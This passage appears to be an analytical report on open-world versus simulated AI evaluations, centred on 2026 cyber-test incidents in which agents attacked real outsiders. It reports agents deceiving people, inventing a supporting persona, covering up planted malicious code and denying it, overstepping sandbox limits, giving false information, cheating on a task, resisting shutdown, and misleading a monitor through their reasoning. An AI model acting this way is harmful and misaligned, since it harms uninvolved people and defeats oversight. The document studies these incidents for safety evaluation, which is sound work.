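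The company's own experience supports the first step. The last step also requires that the trials stay small and that someone can stop the damage. Human reviewers prevented real damage in the company's own trials, which sits awkwardly with the statement in its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." In one case, someone created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person still had to approve purchases. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask about licensing its algorithms for a vending business.

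Andon Labs has a commercial stake in this argument. It builds businesses that run without human decision-makers, and most of the leading AI companies now have one of its vending machines. It would benefit financially if many people believed that safety depends on real deployments. But it also sells simulated evaluations, so it gains little by dismissing simulation altogether, and it has published many embarrassing transcripts from its own shops. Its stake is a stronger reason to question its general conclusions, such as how soon agents could replace a company's staff, than its accounts of specific events, such as whether Mona bought the eggs.

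### Open-world evaluations

Researchers outside the vending business have started to treat such trials as a method in their own right. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, define open-world evaluations as a small number of long tasks in real-world settings, which people assess mainly by studying what the agent did. The group of 17, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, uses five dimensions to decide whether a test belongs in this category:

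- openness, meaning that the agent works in a real deployment setting and not in a sandbox
- length and complexity, with tasks that would take a person days or weeks
- the number of tasks, which is one or a few instead of a large set
- human intervention, so that people can help when the agent gets stuck
- the method of evaluation, which relies on close reading of the agent's logs more than on an average score

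No single criterion determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. The group's survey includes a project in which Claude built a C compiler inside a sandbox, because the project met the other criteria. An open-world evaluation in this sense therefore does not always involve an AI dealing with outsiders.

In the first experiment of the group's own project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which included publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing a review by people whom neither the agent nor the researchers controlled.

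The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a way to cut the cost of these checks from $35 an hour to $3, without being told to.

The AI agent made two notable errors. It could not find login details the researchers had already given it, so they had to step in. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one, and the app passed the review anyway. The researchers stepped in four other times, which they attribute to Apple's requirements or to faults in their own set-up.

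### From what an agent can do to what it tends to do

The researchers told the agent that it was in a test. They think hiding this from leading models is increasingly futile, and a future agent could read about CRUX online. Telling the agent also let them explain which kinds of help it could request without penalty. Most importantly, they were measuring capability, and a success proves capability whether or not the agent believes it is in a test.

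This reasoning does not carry over to propensity, and Kapoor and colleagues recognise that evaluation awareness is most concerning in tests of alignment. They suspect, for example, that the agent may have given the made-up phone number because it knew it was in an evaluation. The run therefore shows that the agent will give false information to a real company in that situation, but not that it would do so for an ordinary user who had not mentioned a test.

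In a capability test, it makes sense for people to remove obstacles for the agent, because the researchers want to see the best it can do. When they want to know how an agent tends to behave, its response to an obstacle may be the most informative part of the test. An agent without its login details might ask for them, give up, or try someone else's, and the researchers won't find out which if a helper quickly supplies them.

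Open settings and close reading of logs are also useful for studying how agents behave. The AI Village, which the organisation AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat, then sets them goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the agents took unintended actions in many of its experiments, including an attempt to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A benchmark that scored only the money raised could have missed the emails. But a sandbox with a simulated email system might have caught the attempt, so the episode is stronger evidence for monitoring everything an agent does than for giving it access to real email.

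### Why one real trial is hard to interpret

Most real-world trials are run only once. In the simulated business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs, so a single run would have had a 40% chance of showing no growth. The month-long office trial was also a single run, and its outcome may reflect luck as much as the model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary more between runs than between two agents, and they advise against using open-world evaluations to compare models' accuracy.

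Real trials also tend to lack a control condition. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and added a manager. Meanwhile, its employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Any of these changes could have improved the profits, though Anthropic suspects that the business may have succeeded in spite of the manager.

A simulation can supply the missing comparison because it can be rerun with one setting changed. When Opus 4.8 did unexpectedly badly in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs ran it again with a lower reasoning setting, and it did much better. At the higher setting, it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens, filled its memory sooner and compressed its history more than twice as often. The company suspects that the model was forgetting things.

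The surroundings also change. Apple may revise its review process, and an agent with internet access may find a published solution to its task. An agent that succeeds next year might therefore be more capable, or it might just have found better instructions online. Customers change too. Anthropic's employees made fewer attempts to trick Claudius over time, so the company turned to the Wall Street Journal for new ones.

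Real counterparts are not always representative, either. Petersson calls the range of people in Anthropic's office "very narrow", and Andon Labs acknowledges that constant attempts to fool its agents make its tests somewhat less realistic. In the earlier formula, a trial among AI researchers who enjoy breaking things gives real counterparts the wrong weights. It may overstate how often ordinary customers would trick an agent, and may reveal little about how the agent would treat a confused pensioner.

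Trials can also miss misconduct because nobody reads everything the agents produce, so a report of no misconduct means only that nobody found any. A long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, and Backlund says that his team is probably missing some things. At the time of the August 2025 report, Andon Labs used other models to monitor its agents in real time, but those models received only short stretches of text and often couldn't determine whether a statement was true. The CRUX researchers discovered the false phone number only in a later round of review.

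Human help can change the result of a trial. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and cheated on the task. With human guidance, one succeeded. A summary that mentioned only the success would mislead readers about the agent's ability and honesty, so the group wants testers to record when, why and how anyone stepped in.

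### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that an agent causes a certain kind of harm with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

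The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean trials.

Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites a 2016 paper on how many miles of driving would demonstrate that such cars are reliable. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death just to show that they are no worse.

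If reviewers notice only a fraction $d$ of the failures in the logs, the result is weaker still, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about $3/(nd)$. If reviewers who catch half of all failures find none in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million uses.

A thousand sales in one shop don't count as a thousand independent trials, because the same agent makes them all, with the same memory and many of the same customers. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that it had seen no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown. If refusal depends on the agent as a whole rather than on each conversation, the company's seven machines amount to about seven trials, despite their 500 users. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 35% on the share of agents that would refuse.

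A clean record is also weaker evidence once the system changes. In Vending-Bench, Claude models lost most of their deceptive habits with Opus 4.8 and regained several with Fable 5, so a clean record for one model would have been a poor guide to its successor. A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a safety engineers' mailing list argues that any change to a line of code or a network parameter invalidates safety claims based on past operation. This is too strict as a general rule, since many changes are harmless.

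One real-world trial can prove that something happens, but not how often. The CRUX experiment showed that an agent can get an app through Apple's review almost unaided, and that an agent will sometimes give a reviewer a false phone number. A single trial with no failures rules out only failure rates above 95%.

Even when it is clear what an agent did, the reason can be unclear. When a Fortune employee told Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, it refused. This could be a worrying sign of self-preservation or sensible security, since a shop agent shouldn't let just any customer switch it off. To tell which, testers would have to repeat the request with different people in charge and see when the agent complied.

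The hardest part of running an open-world trial is repeating it. Repeating the App Store experiment a thousand times would cost about $1 million at the first run's price, and would take 27 years if the runs were done one after another. Running them all at once would be quicker, but it would mean submitting a thousand unneeded apps to Apple. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about this kind of spam a month before they published.

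## How tests connected to the real world can harm outsiders

Submitting a thousand unneeded apps would mostly waste Apple's time. A capable agent with unrestricted internet access can do more serious harm to people uninvolved in the test. The critics' case therefore also depends on its fifth premise, that testers can run open-world trials at acceptable risk. Several incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 are directly relevant to that premise.

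### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

Besides testing for sabotage, AISI regularly measures how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. It gives an agent a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and asks it to retrieve a protected piece of data. In late July 2026, the institute was comparing a new range with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs.

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

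In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected organisations, took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

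In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for a way to complete its task and found an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes to the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that coincidental matches led the agent to mistake two unconnected developers for legitimate targets. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code, invented a second person to vouch for the change, and sent the developers deceptive emails.

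Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, edited its earlier work to make it look harmless, and had its invented supporter join the argument. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

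The attack failed because two people outside the test were careful, and AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases. Its security team learned of the problem on 28 July, about three days after the first unsanctioned action, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI then contacted the people affected and worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, although being lied to and publicly contradicted by an invented person is arguably a harm.

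The set-up was partly to blame. Some agents attempting the new, harder range had received the instructions for the old one and wrongly concluded that they could not solve the task within its limits. But others acted against outsiders even with the correct instructions. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

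The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no cyber filters. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about 20% of runs while five other models never did.

That rate is hard to interpret because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Testers can reset a sandbox between runs, but that doesn't undo changes agents have made on the internet. Nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this if each run started afresh.

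### What the institute changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and a review of how it designs its tests, including whether each task can be solved in the intended way. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. Testers must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

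These controls make a test safer but less open. An agent that can reach only a short list of approved sites will never meet someone like Demir. A live monitor preserves more information, because it lets the agent attempt a harmful act before blocking it. But in July the agent began its cover-up only after Demir had challenged it. If a monitor had blocked the malicious code, the test would have shown the attempted attack but not how the agent behaves when someone catches it.

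### Models connected by mistake

Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests that it believed were isolated from the internet. Each model had to break into a fictional target and was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September.

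| Model | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It took control of a third party's machine, changed settings and viewed one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It put malicious software in a public code library, where 15 real systems installed it, then broke into a security company's database |
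| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application |

The Opus 4.6 agent accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit eight times, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The test gave it no way to quit, so it looked for other ways to finish. Letting it quit might have prevented that incident. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 carried on after reaching the same conclusion.

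Anthropic found the first three cases by searching 141,006 test runs. This search missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts that the company discovered only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

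That result is reassuring, but the reviewer was also a language model, which can be misled. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole environment as simulated, so it raised no alarm. METR's own investigation is therefore a useful check, and Anthropic gave METR access to staff as well as transcripts for it.

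Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations in the July disclosure, and they had not detected the intrusion either. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

Other developers had similar accidents. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a weakness in an outside service, and quotes the contractor Irregular as saying that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed. Willison relays that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular in May, and that it stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Irregular was involved in all of these cases, so they are not independent evidence of how often sandboxes fail. METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no agents hacking third parties.

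The accidents do lend some support to the critics' fourth premise, that real-world trials reveal what simulations miss. Anthropic admits that nothing in its audits before release led it to expect misconduct this severe. Those audits had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such tests, and much of the behaviour recurs in them. As with the vending shops, the designers mainly learned from the real world what to simulate.

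Anthropic also changed its rules for outside testers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks them to run cyber tests without internet access by default, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs live. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If such a claim is false, a model may mistake real systems for part of the simulation. But an instruction alone is weak protection, and the Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends practising emergency shutdowns.

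### Chosen, accidental and AI-caused exposure

AISI chose to expose outsiders to its agents, while Anthropic did so by accident. A closed sandbox is not automatically safe either, because an AI may break out of it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how several OpenAI models got out of a test environment that the company had meant to keep isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

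Only deliberate exposure counts against open-world trials in particular, because they require it. But the AISI incident is an extreme example. The agents' task was a cyberattack, and they ran with their cyber filters off and without live monitoring. A trial in which an agent runs a café requires none of these conditions.

Any test of a capable model, even one in a sandbox, can expose outsiders to risk, whether by accident or through the AI's own actions. This weakens one argument for preferring simulation, but it also counts against open-world trials. If testers can't reliably keep an agent inside a closed environment, they may also struggle to keep it within the limits of an open one.

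The published counts can't show how much riskier it is to connect a test to the real world on purpose than by accident. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. But Anthropic's total covers many models and tasks, and it includes every run in which Claude might have had internet access, so the rate among runs that were actually connected could be far higher.

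### Consent, lasting harm and liability

An Anthropic employee who haggled with Claudius over a tungsten cube knew about the experiment, but Demir and the maintainer had not agreed to be part of a test. AISI couldn't have asked them beforehand, because the agent chose its own targets and chose them by mistake. The same problem arises in a milder form whenever an agent can write to strangers, as with the AI Village's attempted emails.

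A tester can obtain consent only by limiting whom the agent can reach, for example to the customers of one shop. But people who have agreed to take part know they are in a trial and may behave differently as a result, like the Anthropic employees who set out to trick Claudius. Getting consent therefore makes the test somewhat less realistic, although realism was the reason for using real people.

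Supervisors who step in only after a test has caused harm can't always undo it. The public code library removed Mythos 5's malicious software after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. A company can change a stolen password and may be able to restore deleted records, but nobody can make personal information private again once an outsider has seen it.

It is also unclear who would have to pay for such harm. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, compared the disclosures and identified several possible legal claims, including breach of a platform's terms, unauthorised access to computers, and misrepresentation to real people. The AISI incident affected people who had no contract with anyone involved. When a contractor builds the test, a developer supplies the model and a third company runs the evaluation, each could plausibly blame the others.

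The evidence may also be disputed. Investigators will want to know whether an agent understood that its targets were real. AISI says it cannot yet establish this, though later replays examined the question further. The firm points out that the AISI agent edited its own public posts after someone challenged it, so part of the record came from the agent under investigation. The firm recommends independent logs that an agent cannot alter.

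Victims may not learn what happened. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. None of the incidents described here came near that threshold. AISI and Anthropic notified the people affected. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it.

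### The riskiest models to test

A weak agent is fairly safe to connect to the internet because it can't write a convincing lie or break into a company's database. Its tests also don't need to be as realistic, because it is less likely to recognize a simulation. As models improve, realistic tests tend to become both more necessary and more dangerous. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

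Keeping the safeguards on would reduce the danger. AISI turned the filters off to measure capability, but a tester studying how an agent will treat customers should normally test the version that customers will get. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked its first three incidents. However, a trial with working filters reveals less about what the model would do if someone got around them.

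### Why testers might accept the risk

AISI defends its work as a way to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. In Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular similarly argues that these discoveries show the need for rigorous testing. Irregular sells such tests and had built the faulty environments, but the argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. Skipping a test does not remove a model's flaw, and if the developer then releases the model, the flaw reaches far more people, probably with fewer experts reading the logs.

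This reply is strong only if the developer would otherwise release the model in an equally dangerous form. That was not true of Mythos 5, which AISI tested without the filters that applied to public use. The tester also has to notice the problem in time. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, months after releasing the finished model. The open-world trial therefore harmed outsiders without protecting customers.

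### Comparing a trial's harm with the harm it prevents

In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to run a trial in which a new agent would carry out 2,000 tasks among real outsiders. The agent may have a dangerous flaw that simulations have missed. If it does, it will cause an average of $1 of harm per task after release and complete a million tasks before anyone finds the flaw. In the trial, the flaw would cause $50 of harm per task because the company plans to turn off some safeguards.

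If the flaw exists, the trial therefore does $100,000 of harm, and releasing the model without fixing it does $1 million. Let $d$ be the probability that the trial exposes the flaw and the company fixes it before release. The trial prevents more harm than it causes if

$$d \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 100{,}000,$$

which means that $d$ must be above 10%. More generally, if the trial has $n$ tasks, the release has $N$, and each trial task is $m$ times as harmful as a task after release, the condition is

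$$d > \frac{mn}{N} = \frac{50 \times 2{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10\%.$$

This condition doesn't depend on the probability that the model is flawed. A sound model does no harm in the trial or after release, so that probability multiplies both sides equally and cancels out. Two people could therefore disagree about how dangerous the model is and still agree on whether to run the trial, provided they agree on $d$.

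Suppose that the flaw has an 80% chance of showing up during the trial, that reviewers have a 50% chance of noticing it if it does, and that the company then fixes it properly 60% of the time. This gives

$$d = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 24\%,$$

so the trial prevents an expected $240,000 of harm at a cost of $100,000. If reviewers have only a 20% chance of noticing, $d$ falls to 9.6%, and the trial does slightly more harm than it prevents. Nothing about the model has changed, only how well people read the logs.

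The incidents give mixed evidence about $d$. AISI detected its agents' behaviour within days, but through a general security alarm rather than by monitoring the test. Anthropic took months to detect its agents' behaviour, and its first search missed a case. A trial with monitoring like this could easily fall below the threshold.

Live monitoring makes reviewers more likely to notice the flaw and can stop a run before the harm builds up. If monitoring cut the harm in the trial from $50 to $5 per task, the company would need a $d$ of only 1%. However, the trial's benefit includes only what cheaper and safer tests would have missed, so a simulation that could expose the same flaw without hurting anyone would weaken the case for the trial.

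A dollar total also doesn't show who loses the money, and an average can hide a small chance of disaster. When the harm is irreparable, a trial may reveal the flaw only by causing the damage it was supposed to prevent. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for trials like Andon Labs' shops, where people approved purchases and most mistakes cost little. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the premise for a highly capable agent with open internet access and its safeguards off.

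## What models do when they believe their surroundings are simulated

During the July incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real people it was targeting as part of the exercise. This is an example of simulation belief, a model's stated or apparent belief that the people and systems around it are not real. Models form the same belief in sandboxes, where it is correct, and in both settings it makes their conduct harder to interpret.

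This difficulty arose in the episode Petersson described, when Fable considered withholding a refund in the vending simulation. The customer was in fact simulated, so Fable might have paid a real one promptly. But it may also have been looking for an excuse to keep the money, in which case it could have found another for a real customer, such as that the complaint had come too late.

A tester would have to repeat the request while changing what Fable believes about the customer to tell these readings apart. Petersson treats the ambiguity as a reason to move to businesses with real customers. That helps only if the agent believes the customers are real, and the Mythos 5 example shows that it may not.

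### Four combinations of setting and belief

What good or bad conduct proves depends both on whether the setting is real and on whether the model thinks it is.

| Setting | Model thinks it is | What good conduct proves | What bad conduct proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Real | Good evidence for similar real situations, if the simulation is faithful | Strong evidence of a dangerous tendency, because the model was willing to harm people it thought were real |
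| Simulated | Simulated | Little, if the model behaved well because it suspected a test | Ambiguous, as in the refund episode |
| Real | Real | Direct evidence, but only for that kind of situation | The clearest evidence of a dangerous tendency |
| Real | Simulated | Reassuring if the model held back while thinking nobody could get hurt, less so if it suspected a test | The model can do real harm, whether through an honest mistake or a convenient one |

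Models often hold mixed beliefs about whether their surroundings are real. In the July run, Mythos 5 wrote that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews, but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) adds that the model described other users in the same conversation as real people.

A model's behaviour sometimes depends more on whether it believes it has permission than on whether it believes its surroundings are real. When Anthropic replayed the incident in which Opus 4.7 broke into a real company, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. Adding a record of the company's years of business hardly changed how often the model interacted with the company's site (69% before, 67% after). A banner forbidding access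 reduced this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

A model that believes a computer network is fake may attack it more freely than it would a real one, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But if the model also suspects that someone is testing its alignment, it may hold back, and the test can then understate the danger. Testers who record both beliefs simply as "awareness" won't know which way to adjust the result.

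### Replaying the July attack

AISI and Anthropic both replayed the attack on the GitHub project without letting the model reach the internet. These replays come close to directly testing whether a sandbox can reveal how an advanced AI behaves in the real world, because the researchers already knew what the model had done there.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They first removed words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly implied that real people and systems were fake. They then applied up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real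 person with no connection to the evaluation, and that the model was on the real internet.

The researchers let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator wrote the results of its commands. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it whether attacking would be within the rules and whether the attack would harm a real person.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, which puts the true rate at 89% or higher with 95% confidence. AISI counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so some replays may not have ended in a completed attack.

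The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, so the instruction was far more effective than facts about the maintainer, but not reliable.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when questioned separately, they said that doing so would hurt a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When AISI instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Asking about harm may make a model more cautious than it is while working.

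Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this without details of the training. Whatever the cause, the gap between the model's answers and its actions is a good reason not to replace a simulated task with an interview. Mythos 5 could have assured a tester that it would not attack a stranger, then attacked one.

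### Why warnings worked early and failed late

Anthropic's replays seem at first to conflict with AISI's. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to Infobae, that rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could hurt real people.

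Anthropic had also run similar experiments on its own earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The table compares the main results.

| Incident and researchers | What they added | When | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, AISI | 16 edits about the real maintainer | About to submit the code | Continued in 25 of 25 replays |
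| GitHub, AISI | The same edits and an instruction not to attack | About to submit the code | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| GitHub, Anthropic | A warning about harm to real people | Before the attack | Started it in 13%, down from 83% |
| GitHub, Anthropic | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | During the attack | Stopped in 5%, up from 2% |
| PyPI, Anthropic | Signs that the internet was real | About to commit to the plan | Went ahead in about 45%, with or without them |
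| PyPI, Anthropic | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Just before its next action | Never used the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |

Timing explains most of the difference. Anthropic's warning worked when it came before the attack, while AISI made its edits after Mythos 5 had settled on a target and prepared its code. Anthropic's intervention during the attack had almost as little effect as AISI's edits. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that after several steps, the model's notes on its progress make the plan seem already approved.

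The PyPI experiments show how quickly a warning can lose its effect. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were within bounds. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

Timing does not fully explain why a single line worked so well in the PyPI replays while AISI's 16 edits failed, since some of those edits also stated plainly that the maintainer was real. The line was the last thing the model read, whereas AISI's edits were part of a longer summary. AISI also followed the model for up to 50 turns, while Anthropic followed it for about five. If a model had an independent 5% chance of returning to an attack on each turn, it would do so in 23% of five-turn replays but 92% of 50-turn replays. Anthropic's shorter replays may therefore make a warning's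 effect seem to last longer than it does.

### Biased reasoning about what is real

In July, Anthropic said of its own incidents that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September and now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

One reason was an experiment in which Anthropic took each tool result that Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI incident and showed it to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, after about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of a simulation and didn't say whether the rest were real or simulated.

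This comparison overstates the bias somewhat, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while Mythos 5 was free to ignore the question. Anthropic had also told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, so it had some reason to expect a fake internet. But that expectation should weaken as evidence of a real one builds up. Suppose that a model starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and that each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds that the internet is real by $2^7 = 128$, making it slightly more likely to be real than simulated.

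Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. After the software condensed the model's history for the second time, the figure rose again to about 40%. How often the model acknowledged possible real effects seems to have depended less on the evidence than on how much of its own recent work was in its context.

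Other answers also give reason to doubt its sincerity. When Anthropic told the model that its answer would be a private note that no operator would read, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, in 56% of cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions.

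AISI found a similar pattern, which it calls motivated reasoning, in the GitHub replays. It listed 15 arguments that Mythos 5 and other models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and judged them all clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. In 12%, it took dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. It also argued that no responsible organiser would make it attack a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes the organisers intended the attack.

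Careless reasoning should produce invalid arguments that the maintainer is real as well as that the maintainer is not, but AISI saw no clearly invalid arguments for the maintainer being real. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. AISI suspects that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records but no increase during training, and it did not identify a single root cause.

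Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. This doesn't prove that the model secretly knew they were real. The tool can produce false text, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

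The link between belief and action matters more for predicting what a model will do. In replays of the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, it said that its target might be real about 11% of the time. Signs of a real internet raised that to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. In that situation, its willingness to act did not depend on thinking that nothing was real.

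### What the sandbox reproduced

The replays reproduced the decision to attack, the persistence and the bad arguments about who was real. But they started partway through a real transcript, which the researchers had chosen because the model misbehaved in it. The replays therefore show that a model can continue a real attack in a sandbox, but not that it would have started one there.

AISI's second experiment addresses this weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues invented 100 cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models through them in simulated settings. Each run opened with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise, as could happen in a long real task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

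In the real July test, Mythos 5 had acted against outsiders in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The simulation therefore ranked the two models correctly, and the ratio between them was similar, at roughly nine to one in the simulation and seven to one in the real test. The close match is partly luck, because the real ratio depends on a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol and the July count included other kinds of misconduct.

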